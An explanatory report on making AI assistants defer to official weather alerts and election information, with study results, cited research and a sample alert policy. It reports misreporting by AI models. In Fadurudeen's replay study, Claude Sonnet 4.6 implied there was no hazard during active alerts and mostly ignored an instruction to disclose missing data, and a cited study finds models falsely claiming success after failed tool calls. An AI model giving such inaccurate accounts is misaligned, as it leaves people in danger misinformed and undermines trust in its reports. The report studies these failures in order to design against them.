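An assistant that checked during the August delay could have received a quick, well-formed but empty reply while a warning was held up before reaching the API. According to the National Weather Service's *General FAQs*, each API response includes how long a program may keep it and when the data last changed. Software can use this information to reject an old empty list, but not to detect a warning that never reached the API. When the agency announces an outage, the assistant should stop reporting "none in force" for the affected area and direct people to a channel that still works, as weather radio did in August.

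Programmers sometimes blur the difference between a failed request and an empty result by accident. The Model Context Protocol's beginner tutorial, *Build an MCP server*, has readers write a tool for US weather alerts. If a request fails, the Python version returns "Unable to fetch alerts or no alerts found." If the request succeeds and there are no alerts, it returns "No active alerts for this state." The first message therefore appears only when something has gone wrong, but it suggests that there may simply be no alerts. Temporal, which makes software for running programs reliably, reuses that message in its own tutorial but omits the check for an empty result, so its code returns a blank string when there are no alerts.

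The version of the beginners' tutorial in the programming language TypeScript has the opposite fault. It requests all alerts from the past seven days and labels them "Active alerts", so last week's flood warning could appear as current. The Model Context Protocol's *Build your first server* handles empty results better because it marks a failed request as an error and gives a separate reply when a state has no active alerts.

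Web search can't establish that no warning is in force. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect that it has failed. It can return pages about past floods at Alder Creek whether or not a warning is in force today, so the model has no empty list to interpret.

### Fadurudeen's replay of real alerts

The best evidence on how a model responds without alert data comes from a November 2026 study by Fadurudeen, who built Stormwise, an open-source server that gives a voice assistant advice on preparing for severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen compared Stormwise with a version that received only the season and the current weather. Its response stated that there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

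To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen logged real alerts and weather for 61 US cities and six cities abroad over four days in October 2026. He saved the records as 117 fixed cases so he could replay the same evidence under different conditions. Of the cases, 69 had an active official alert, 32 were in the US with no active alert, and 16 were in places the agency doesn't cover.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every case under five conditions. In four, it had to fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps and its reasoning. In the fifth, it received only the question "What should I do to prepare in [place]?" When given alerts, the model received their names, severity, urgency, area and headline, but not the full official instructions.

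A false reassurance was a reply that denied an alert or a hazard in an alert case. A false alarm was any severity above "none" in a quiet case. The last column counts only false alarms of "moderate" or higher.

| Condition | False reassurance | False alarm | Moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, Stormwise's production prompt | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% | 3.1% |
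| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose the gap | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% | 46.9% |
| Question only | 0% (0 of 69) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In all 69 alert cases, the model responded to the bare question by asking what the user was preparing for and gave no advice about the place, so the zero for that question isn't a success.

Giving the model the alerts eliminated false reassurance in this sample. Telling it to say that it couldn't see live alerts, and to point people to official sources, did not reduce false reassurance. Fourteen cases produced a false reassurance only with that instruction and nine only without it, but chance could easily explain the difference, so it doesn't show that the instruction made things worse.

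Fadurudeen also read and sorted every reply in the alert cases. The table below leaves out the bare question.

| Type of reply | Alerts, production | Alerts, neutral | No alerts, neutral | No alerts, told to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that there was no hazard | 0 | 0 | 26 | 31 |
| Played down the alert | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Addressed a different hazard | 4 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| Dealt with the hazard correctly | 58 | 65 | 17 | 9 |
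| Disclosed that it couldn't see alerts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Gave no answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The false reassurances described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, without flatly denying that an alert existed. Without alerts, the model still handled the hazard correctly in 17 cases under the neutral prompt, presumably because the weather readings indicated it.

### Quiet days and the effect of one sentence

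The quiet cases matter because an assistant could avoid false reassurance by always sounding worried. With alert data and a neutral prompt, the model raised some concern in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, even though the list of alerts it received was empty. These concerns were milder than those it raised without alert data. It graded 27 of them "minor" and one "moderate", whereas without alert data it graded 15 of the 32 cases "moderate".

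The alert data prevented most of the serious false alarms, and the production prompt removed the minor ones. Raising a minor concern once on a quiet day does little harm, but people have reason to ignore an assistant that raises one nearly every time.

Fadurudeen suspected that one sentence in the production prompt was responsible. It instructed the model to say plainly and briefly when there were no active alerts, and not to invent urgency. He preregistered this hypothesis and tested it on all 117 cases. Adding the sentence to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 28 of the 32 quiet cases to 10 (31.3%), but removing it from the production prompt raised them only from zero to one.

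The sentence helps a sparse prompt a great deal, but something else in the production version must also discourage false alarms. It could be the form, which gave "no active alerts right now" as an example of a main concern. Fadurudeen removed that phrase from the neutral versions because it might affect the results. The phrase may also explain why the Tucson version denied the alerts outright, although no reply in the replay did. If so, the phrase helps on quiet days but is dangerous when the alert data is missing. Nobody has tested this, but a developer can avoid the risk by showing the model such a phrase only after a completed check.

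### Test messages, missed errors and failed calls

All ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the dataset were tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model's reply described one of them as a test. Stormwise didn't check the status field that marks test messages in the Common Alerting Protocol, so it could have presented a test to a user as a real warning. The Model Context Protocol tutorial code described above doesn't filter out tests either.

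An automatic measure of false reassurance searched the replies for set patterns of words. It caught only four of the 57 cases that Fadurudeen found by reading, and it wrongly flagged 17 other replies. It also produced the wrong result on one of the study's main questions, because it indicated that the disclosure instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%. Pattern matching is poorly suited to this job because a reply such as "A pleasant evening for a walk by the creek" can reassure someone without using any particular phrase.

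The production system also failed to return a usable answer in four of its 117 calls, three of them alert cases in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Stormwise limited replies to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Fadurudeen replayed the failed cases, the new replies used between 439 and 488 tokens, and he inferred that the original replies had hit the limit. Complicated alerts need longer answers, so a tight limit can leave people without an answer when they have the most to deal with, though raising it takes only a one-line change.

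### How far to trust the results

Fadurudeen built Stormwise, designed the study and labelled all the replies. He had also entered Stormwise in a competition with prize money. He hid the name of each condition while labelling, but a reply that mentioned a specific warning would have revealed that the model had alert data.

He also changed the labels after seeing some results. In a first pass, he checked only for false reassurance and found it in six of the 66 production replies (9.1%). He then wrote the categories in the table above and applied them to every reply, and this time he labeled no production reply a false reassurance. He reasoned that the six earlier replies had all named the real alert or hazard, even if some played it down.

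That is a fair reading of "denies an alert", but a user who hears that a flood warning is nothing much may also stay put. A stricter standard would count every reply that implied there was no hazard, played down the alert or addressed a different hazard. That gives seven of the 66 production replies, compared with 52 of 69 under the neutral prompt without alerts. Disagreements about labels can't explain a gap that large, so the benefit of alert data looks solid. The exact figure of zero is less certain, because even on Fadurudeen's own labels the true rate could be as high as 5.5%.

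The 37.7% also doesn't measure the rate for the deadliest hazards. None of the alerts was graded Extreme, only nine of the 69 cases were Severe, and 21 were coastal alerts. Tornadoes, tropical storms, heat and wildfires were almost absent. False reassurance might be rarer in a thunderstorm, when the current weather looks threatening, and more common before a tsunami, when the weather can look perfect. The 69 cases came from only 59 independent events.

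Many short-lived warnings are missing because the computer collecting the alerts was asleep for 77% of the four days. The National Weather Service's API keeps alerts for seven days, so Fadurudeen could probably have recovered most of them when he ran the study on the last day of collection, although he describes the gap as impossible to repair afterwards. He might not have been able to recover the matching weather readings.

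The results come from one model and one system during one week in October. They are enough to show that missing alert data can cause frequent false reassurance, and that a developer shouldn't assume a disclosure instruction will fix it. A developer can't use them to estimate how often another assistant will make the same mistake.

### Why the disclosure instruction may have failed

Similar instructions have worked after failed tool calls. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, telling models to be transparent cut false claims of success by more than half. Fadurudeen notes the contrast but has no explanation beyond the differences between the two studies, so what follows is conjecture.

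Judging by the replies, the model mostly did not follow the instruction. Only 12 of the 69 replies disclosed the gap. Fadurudeen classed any reply that mentioned the gap as a disclosure, even if it was also reassuring, so the 31 false reassurances presumably didn't mention it.

One possible reason is that nothing in the model's input looked wrong. The input to Zhu and colleagues' models showed a failed tool call, such as a timeout or a missing file. Fadurudeen's model was told that it had no access to live alerts, but its only data about the place was an ordinary weather report. A report of mild weather would have looked like evidence of safety.

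The form may also have pushed the model towards an answer, because it required a severity from "none" to "extreme" and had no option for "not checked". The status line that worked for Sethi and colleagues gave the model a set way to report failure, as did Zhu and colleagues' four fields.

Replaying the alert cases in four versions could separate these explanations. One version would add a visible result reading "alerts: not checked", another would add a "not checked" option to the form, and the others would have both or neither. The main problem was probably the missing evidence if the visible result alone reduced false reassurance, and probably the form if only the new option did.

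A developer who reuses the status line for an alert feed would have to change it. Sethi and colleagues instruct the model to write FAILED whenever a tool returns an empty result. That made sense in their tests, where every question had an answer that the tool should have returned. With an alert feed, an empty list from a completed check usually means that no alert is in force, so the model would report a failure on nearly every day without an alert. The line needs a separate value for each of the four states, and the server should set that value.

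## Putting the official record in front of the user

After the server finds a live alert, the assistant has to get it to the user. It can link to the issuer's page, show the alert as a card, quote the issuer's text in its reply, or connect the user to a phone line.

| Form of delivery | Who chooses the words | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The issuer | Leads to the issuer's latest version | Many users never open it |
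| Alert card | The issuer, with ordinary software doing the layout | The user sees it without doing anything | It may not answer the exact question |
| Unchanged insertion | The issuer for the facts, the model for the rest | It fits the question and keeps exact values | The model can pick the wrong fact or surround it with misleading text |
| Phone line or person | Whoever answers | A person can handle a problem that no record covers | Callers may have to wait |

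A card suits most live alerts because software produces it without the language model. At Alder Creek, the card would show the event, the instruction, the issuer, a map and the time of the check. The software can also update a card in an open chat. When the office cancels its warning at 6:10 p.m., the card can change to "cancelled", while a sentence the model wrote at 5:30 stays the same.

A phone line is better for someone who can't leave the house without help. The assistant should give the emergency number to people in danger, and the sheriff's non-emergency number to people who only want to know whether Creek Road is open.

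### Inserting official text unchanged

A model can write a reply about a record without copying any of its values. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call this symbolically grounded generation. For the Alder Creek warning, it could work like this:

1. The software gives the model the record, with the name of each field.
2. The model writes a reply with field names in double braces where the values belong.
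3. The software replaces each name with the stored value, and converts times to local time by a fixed rule.
4. If a name doesn't match any field, the software holds the reply back and shows the card instead.

In step 2, the model might write this:

```
Yes, the {{issuer}} has a {{event}} in force at your
address. It expects flooding until
{{flooding_expected_until}}. {{instruction}}
```

The resident then reads, "Yes, the Alder Weather Office has a Flash Flood Warning in force at your address. It expects flooding until 8:30 p.m. Stay away from the creek. Do not drive through water." The model can't miscalculate the time or soften the instructions because it doesn't write either.

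Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of basketball games, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. More than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field, while a simple program that searched the finished text for matching values was right less than half the time. On 32 questions about company finances, however, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% when it had to write references, while GPT-4 lost only a few points.

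Deterministic quoting applies the same idea to whole passages. *Deterministic Quoting*, by mattyyeung, describes a version from Invetech, a medical device design company. The software splits documents into short passages and gives each one a unique reference. The model writes its answer with quotations and their references. The software then discards the model's version of each quotation, uses the reference to look up the stored passage, and displays that passage in a blue box.

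The developers compared this with an ordinary retrieval system on 60 questions. Every quotation in a blue box was exact, as the design guarantees. The surrounding text had a 2% rate of invented content, against 12% for the ordinary system. The quotation was relevant in 92% of cases, against 90%, a difference of about one question. Because the test was small and the developers ran it themselves on private data, it shows little more than that the method didn't obviously make answers worse.

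*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system for answering questions about health records. The system first selects the relevant sentences from the record. A model then drafts a template, and software inserts those sentences into it unchanged.

Another approach is to check the number after the model writes it. In Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), from the World Bank, the model tags each number with the official record it came from. The display software compares the two and adds a "verified" mark only if they match. A number that fails the check gets a warning, and a number with no tag gets no mark. The publisher can set how close a match must be. For example, economic growth of 5.7% could pass as "6%" if rounding to a whole number is allowed, while a drug dose would have to match exactly. This works well for statistics, which people often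 want rounded. Insertion is safer for a flood warning, because checking can still leave a wrong time on the screen with a warning beside it.

### Exact words in a misleading reply

Insertion guarantees that a value came from the record, but it may be the wrong value. If the model writes `{{checked_at}}` where `{{flooding_expected_until}}` belongs, the resident will read that the office expects flooding until 5:30 p.m., which is the current time. In mattyyeung's test, the 92% figure means about five of the 60 answers had an irrelevant quotation.

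The model's own words can also make an accurate quotation misleading. "The rain has stopped, so you'll probably be fine, but the office's standard advice is 'Stay away from the creek'" quotes the office accurately but encourages the resident to ignore it. Adding "no" before `{{event}}` would reverse the meaning of the record. Solatorio's check has the same gap because it compares a number only with the record that the model named, so a sentence giving the 2024 growth figure as the 2023 figure would still get the check's mark. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer.

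We can't rely on readers to catch these mistakes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball summaries, some of which had one reference swapped for another with a similar value. In half of the summaries, people could hover over a number to see which field it came from. With this feature, they worked 20% faster and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at telling whether a summary contained an error.

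The software should therefore limit what the model can choose. It can give the model only the alerts that are live at the user's location, leave out fields the reply doesn't need, such as `checked_at`, and reject a draft that omits the issuer or the instruction. These limits don't stop the model from writing "you'll probably be fine", so for the most dangerous hazards, the software should show the card first and have the model add text only if the user asks something the card doesn't answer.

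### What people do with links

People rarely open the sources cited in an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without a summary.

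People may simply get AI summaries on questions that need no further reading. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences remained after they allowed for each person's habits and the form of the search, but they couldn't establish cause from browsing records alone.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 1,065 US desktop users, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Participants installed a browser extension that hid Google's AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group. The table covers searches that would normally produce an overview.

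| | Overview hidden | Overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Searches with no such click | 54% | 72% |

The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Google doesn't place overviews at random, so position may not fully explain the effect, but the result is a good argument for putting an official card above the assistant's composed text. Users whose overviews were hidden were as satisfied with their searches as everyone else.

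Chatbots send people to other sites even less often. According to Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on US desktops between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many questions and many sessions don't involve a web search. But 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside site in those ten months.

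Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to leave AI Overviews without losing its place in Google's ordinary results. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) found that a week after the option opened, more than 99.5% of nearly 15,000 sites that block AI companies' data-collecting programs still appeared as sources in overviews. If a public body such as a weather office left to win readers back, the move could backfire, because the overview might then describe the office's warning from someone else's page.

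### When a bare link is worse than an imperfect summary

The decision rule counted users who never follow a link as part of c, the loss from handing off. To see how much they matter, let n be the share of users who don't follow the link and U the loss for someone who gets no answer. The cost c now covers only the delay and effort for those who do follow it. A bare link then has an expected loss of

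(1 − n)(qL + c) + nU

and it is worse than a summary when this is more than pL.

In the earlier evacuation question, L = 1,000, q = 0.001 and c = 2. If an order is in force 2% of the times people ask, and having no answer is as harmful as being wrongly told there is no order, then U is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If a fire is close and that share rises to 30%, U is 300. The last two columns give the error rate below which a summary is better than a bare link.

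| Users who never follow the link | Ordinary day (U = 20) | Fire nearby (U = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 54% | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| 85% | 1.7% | 25.5% |

The 54% is the share of searches that led to no outside click when Agarwal and Sen hid the overview. The 85% comes from Pew's figure for pages without a summary. Both are probably higher than the share of people who would ignore an evacuation link, because some of those searchers found what they needed on the results page or tried another search.

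Even so, a bare link can do more harm than an imperfect summary, particularly when the danger is greatest. If a fire is nearby and half of users ignore the link, a summary that is wrong one time in ten does less harm. A model writing from the county's current record could plausibly be that accurate, but one writing from memory couldn't. If it always replies "no order", it is wrong for the 30% of users who are under an order, which is as harmful as giving nobody an answer. A bare link is better than that if even a few people follow it.

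A card has a lower expected loss than either alternative. The loss is 3 if everyone reads the card and rises to only 4.7 if 10% of users ignore it on an ordinary day.

Putting a link to the official page under a summary barely reduces the expected loss. A summary that is wrong 2% of the time has an expected loss of 20. If 1% of users click the link, as in the summaries Pew studied, and the official page corrects every error those users read, the loss falls to 19.83.

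### How people respond to warnings

People are probably more willing to follow a link in an emergency, because they look for confirmation before they act. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) says that this behavior, which researchers call "milling", happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. But people don't necessarily look on an official site. Science Focus' *Missile threat?* reports that most residents turned to social media or major news outlets after Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. Some people now ask an assistant, as the Gemini subscriber did about the tsunami.

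Someone who asks an assistant about a warning may have already seen it and want a second opinion. The best reply gives the official record and, if one exists, a second official source such as the county's own notice. A vague reply leaves them searching elsewhere during an emergency such as a flood.

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) found in *Milling and Public Warnings* that longer warning messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation, which shortens the delay before they act. This is a reason to put the full instruction, place and time on the card instead of a headline and a "learn more" button.

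Developers may also worry about the "cry wolf" effect. The evidence for it is mixed and comes mostly from studies of tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms in the US.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning. Those in counties with a higher rate of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet most people underestimated the rate. Almost 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's own estimates also didn't predict whether they took protective action. It isn't clear how people could respond to a rate they don't perceive, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

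*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* uses casualty records to estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false alarm rate raises expected deaths from a tornado by 12–29%.

By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found in four surveys across the south-eastern United States that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took action. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But an effect would be hard to detect in these surveys because nearly everyone had experienced so many false alarms. The average rate in respondents' counties was almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false.

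This evidence is too weak to justify hiding official alerts to avoid tiring users. It also doesn't show that false alarms from an assistant are harmless. A county may get a few tornado warnings a year, but someone might ask an assistant about the weather every morning, and none of these studies tested anything that frequent. The assistant should show every live alert for the user's location and add no alarms of its own.

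### Spoken replies and other languages

A voice assistant can't show a card, so a listener who misses a time can't look back at it. The software can still insert the official text before converting the reply to speech. The reply should start with the event and the instruction, because the listener may already be leaving, and then give the issuer and the expected end time. The National Weather Service's 360-character phone message is often better for this than the full bulletin because it takes less than half a minute to read aloud.

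The reply should also name the place, as in "for Alder Creek," so the listener can notice if it is wrong. A smart speaker may still have the address of its owner's previous home. If the owner has a phone, the assistant can also send the card there.

Inserting the official text unchanged doesn't help people who can't read its language. A Vietnamese reply, for example, would have an English instruction in the middle. The software should first look for an `info` block in the user's language. If there isn't one, it can still translate the coded fields reliably, because CAP has only a handful of values for each and a human translator can check them all in advance. The instruction needs a fresh translation, which the assistant should label as its own and show beside the original. If the county has a phone line with interpreters, the card should also show its number.

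### Overloaded sites and dead addresses

Links work worst when many people need them at once, because each click adds to the load on the issuer's site. Cards need far fewer requests, because an assistant's server can fetch the national alert feed every 30 seconds and build everyone's cards from that copy. The issuer then gets two requests a minute from that assistant, however many people ask. The server still has to check the age of its copy.

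Official addresses also change, as the tsunami center's did shortly before the Kuril Islands earthquake. A model that learned the old address in training could keep recommending it for years, or invent a plausible one. The model should therefore never write an official address itself. The software can insert addresses from a list the developer maintains, as it does with times and instructions.

Someone has to test the list of agency links, checking that each page loads and shows the agency's name and a recent update. Loading alone isn't enough, because a new owner can put a working page at an abandoned address. A phone number beside the link gives the user another option if the site fails during a disaster.

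The card should also make sense without the link. If the resident of Alder Creek loses their connection on the way to higher ground, the screen should still show the instruction and when the flooding is expected to end.

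## Writing the deferral policy down

If a company never writes down its deferral policy, nobody can tell whether a bad reply broke a rule or followed one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published something about how their assistants should behave. Outsiders can test at least some of what they have published about voting in the 2026 US midterms, but the published rules on floods and other emergencies are much more general.

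### What the companies have published

OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behavior. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and no instruction in a conversation can override a root-level rule. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how an assistant should handle false premises. The new section should help when an assistant can't reach a feed, and the clarification should help when someone asks when a non-existent evacuation order will end.

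A rule's rank can matter as much as its content. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline in the February 2025 version of the spec. A company's instruction to give short, confident answers would have overridden it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should by default refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever instructions it gets from an operator (a company that builds a product on it). Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

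The emergency rule could be hard to apply. In one of the constitution's examples, an airline may instruct Claude not to discuss current weather conditions, and Claude should assume there is a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. Suppose a passenger asks the airline's assistant at 5:30 p.m. whether to take Creek Road to the airport. The creek is over its banks, so there is a risk to life, but the passenger hasn't mentioned a flood and the assistant won't know about it unless it checks. Careful readers of the constitution could disagree about the right reply.

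Anthropic may keep some of its rules private. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith mention more specific guidelines, such as how to weigh search results of differing reliability, but don't promise to publish them all. They also acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not always match the document. OpenAI likewise calls the Model Spec a statement of intended behavior, though its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes early results on how closely its models followed the spec.

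Google's public commitment is to prioritize authoritative election information in Search and the Gemini app, and to link directly to official resources.

### Voting questions in the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are a good test of a deferral policy because they have official answers that differ by state and change between elections. In 2024 Google restricted election answers in Gemini and AI Overviews. By September 2026 it was adding official data on polling places and registration deadlines, along with results from The Associated Press, to Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

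Similarly, by 20 October, ChatGPT could give voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local officials, and link to official sources (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). OpenAI says election officials "remain the authority" on voting rules and certified results.

Anthropic instead shows a banner on its own site, Claude.ai, that directs people who ask about certain voting topics to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service (Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026)). The banner appears in addition to Claude's usual reply (Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*), so the reply can still give a voter the wrong deadline even though the banner links to the correct one.

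| Published rule | When it applies | What should happen | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's emergency rule | A risk to human life | Referral to emergency services, or basic safety information | Replies to test cases, but not where the threshold is |
| Claude's election banner | Voter registration, polling locations, election dates or ballot information | Banner pointing to TurboVote | Whether the banner appears |
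| ChatGPT's election data | Registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements | Data from Democracy Works, with official links | Whether the reply matches the official record |
| Google's election tools | Election questions, with no fuller definition | Official data and resources | Whether the data is right, but not when it should have appeared |
| OpenAI's section on limits | Any conversation | A clear account of what the assistant can and can't do | Very little without a more exact standard |

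Claude's banner rule is the easiest to test because it names its topics and a tester can see whether the banner appears. But none of the three companies' election announcements gives a maximum age for the data or explains what users see if the data service fails.

Anthropic also tested two models on more than 600 election prompts and reported that they searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. These figures don't measure whether a model found the right page or repeated it correctly. For a topic as serious as evacuation orders, even a 5% rate of failing to check would be far too high.

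The most detailed outside check is States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which collected 402 replies from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews in January and February 2026, before the autumn integrations. The researchers found no factual errors, compared with error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% in a smaller set of questions a few months earlier. But ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time and mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its replies.

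ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2% of replies about the nearest polling place but in 33.6% of replies to other questions. States United attributes the difference to the fact that an assistant can't match a voter's address to a precinct, so it has to send the voter to the official lookup tool. ChatGPT usually answered a question itself when it could write a plausible answer.

Google's summaries mentioned the state site in 55.6% of replies until about 2 February, when Google began to replace many of them with plain lists of links. States United reports 0% for those lists. That figure is harsh, because the lists seen without a signed-in account still had an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, though they lacked the text that had told voters which link to trust. States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its answer mentioned making AI search more profitable.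 That is poor evidence of Google's motives, since a model can generate a plausible reason without having any information about the real one.

Other checks were less favorable. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error. Forum AI tested more chatbots and probably asked about much more than voting procedure. In September, a study found that nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated (Nix, 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*). McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong the day before the election.

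### The parts of a testable policy

A rule is testable if two people checking the same reply against it would agree on whether the assistant followed it. A deferral policy needs eight parts, and each is easy to write too vaguely to test.

| Part | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Take care with emergencies | Check for alerts if the classifier scores the question above 0.11 |
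| Source register | Use official sources | For floods at Alder Creek, use the Alder Weather Office's feed |
| Maximum age | Use recent data | Reject a feed more than two minutes old |
| Required fields | Include the key details | Show the issuer, event, instruction, area, time sent and expected end |
| Wording for each state | Be honest about limits | If both feeds fail, show "I couldn't check for flood alerts" |
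| Order of precedence | Weigh conflicting sources | If two official bodies disagree about a danger, show both, the more serious first |
| Fallback | Have a backup | After three seconds without a reply, call the national feed |
| Log | Keep records | Store the feed's name, the time of the request and the identifier of each alert |

The source register is a table that lists the official issuer for each topic and place. The entry for floods at Alder Creek would list the weather office, its feed, a backup and a telephone number. Creek Road needs a separate entry under road closures, with the sheriff as the issuer. If the sheriff publishes no feed, the entry lists only a telephone number, which the assistant gives to the user.

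A shorter maximum age makes an outdated warning less likely, but it also makes the assistant reject more feeds that are merely slow. If a flood warning changes once an hour on average during a storm, a copy that is two minutes old has a 1 − e^(−2/60), or 3.3%, chance of being out of date. At 30 seconds, the chance is 0.8%. A two-minute limit is reasonable if the card keeps updating after it appears.

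The order of precedence matters only when two official bodies disagree about a danger. The register assigns each declared fact, such as a road closure, to a single issuer, so the order doesn't apply there.

The log creates a privacy problem because it records where people were and what they were afraid of. The software needs an exact location to test whether someone is inside a warning's polygon, but it can then discard the location and store only the name of the area and the result of the test.

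### A policy for weather alerts

This policy is for an assistant that covers Alder Creek. The thresholds are illustrative.

```
WEATHER ALERT POLICY, VERSION 3

When a question arrives
 1. If the user describes danger to life, show the emergency
    number at once, then continue.
 2. Check for alerts if the question matches the topic list
    (weather, floods, storms, heat, official alerts), if the
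    classifier scores it above 0.11, or if the model asks for
    a check. Otherwise answer and stop.
 3. Find the place. If it is unknown, reply "Where are you?
    I haven't checked for alerts yet" and stop.
 4. Look up the place and hazard in the source register.
    If there is no entry, go to 8d.

Fetch
 5. Call the issuer's feed. Reject the result if it takes over
    3 seconds, if its timestamp is over 2 minutes old, or if
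    any records are missing.
 6. If that fails, do the same with the backup feed.
    If both fail, go to 8e.
 7. Sort the alerts:
    LIVE          in force at this place
    UNDETERMINED  no usable area to test
    OUT OF DATE   expired and not replaced or cancelled, but
                  the hazard's expected end has not passed
    An alert with no expiry time stays live until the issuer
    cancels or replaces it.

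Step 8 sets out what the assistant shows. For a LIVE alert, it shows a card with the issuer, event, instruction, area, time sent and expected end. If there is no instruction, the card uses the approved safety line for that hazard. An UNDETERMINED or OUT OF DATE alert gets the same card, with a heading that explains the problem. If step 7 found no alerts, the assistant says, "[Issuer] had no [hazard] alert in force for [place] at [time]." If alerts for that hazard and place aren't covered, it says, "I can't check [hazard] alerts for [place]," and adds the responsible office's number, if known. If the feed is down, it says, "I couldn't check for [hazard] alerts," and adds the issuer's number and the last known warning, marked as old. If two official bodies' records conflict, the assistant shows both, the more serious first (step 9). The model may write below this text but can't change it (step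 10).

Log
11. Store the policy version, trigger, area, feed, time of
    request, feed's time stamp, alert identifiers and the
    text shown.
```

At 5:30 p.m., someone in the house by the creek asks, "The creek looks high. Should I move the car?" No word on the topic list appears, but the classifier gives the question a score of 0.62, so the software runs the check. The weather office's feed is 24 seconds old and has a live flood warning for the house. The user gets the card, and the log gets this entry:

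```
17:30:04 | policy 3 | trigger: classifier 0.62 | Alder Creek
feed: Alder Weather Office | feed time: 17:29:40
alerts: ALDER-FF-2 | shown: 8a
```

The card covers the more urgent question but doesn't mention the car. Rule 10 allows the model to add a sentence, and a bad one, such as "move it to the other side of the creek", would contradict the office's instruction. The developer could prevent the model from adding anything below a flood warning, but then many people wouldn't get an answer to their question.

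The next user, who has turned off location sharing, asks, "What does a flash flood warning mean?" The word "flood" triggers a check, and because the location is unknown, rule 3 makes the assistant reply, "Where are you?" This is a fault in the policy, because the user only wanted a definition. Rule 3 should let the assistant answer the general part of a question and then add that it hasn't checked for alerts. Mistakes like this are easy to miss until someone tests the rule with a question.

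Finally, suppose the office's feed froze at 4:10 p.m. and the backup is down. At 5:30 a camper in the hills asks, "Can we go back to our tent?" The software rejects the feed because it is 80 minutes old. It shows a message that it couldn't check, along with the office's number and the 4:10 warning, marked as old. The office had given the hills an all clear at 5:25, so the camper may stay away needlessly, but that is much less harmful than telling a camper it's safe to return when it isn't.

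### Training, system prompt or software

A company can enforce a rule by training the model to follow it, putting it in the system prompt (instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation), or writing it into the software around the model. Anthropic uses all three methods. It trains Claude to treat political views even-handedly, repeats this rule in the Claude.ai system prompt, and displays the election banner outside the generated reply.

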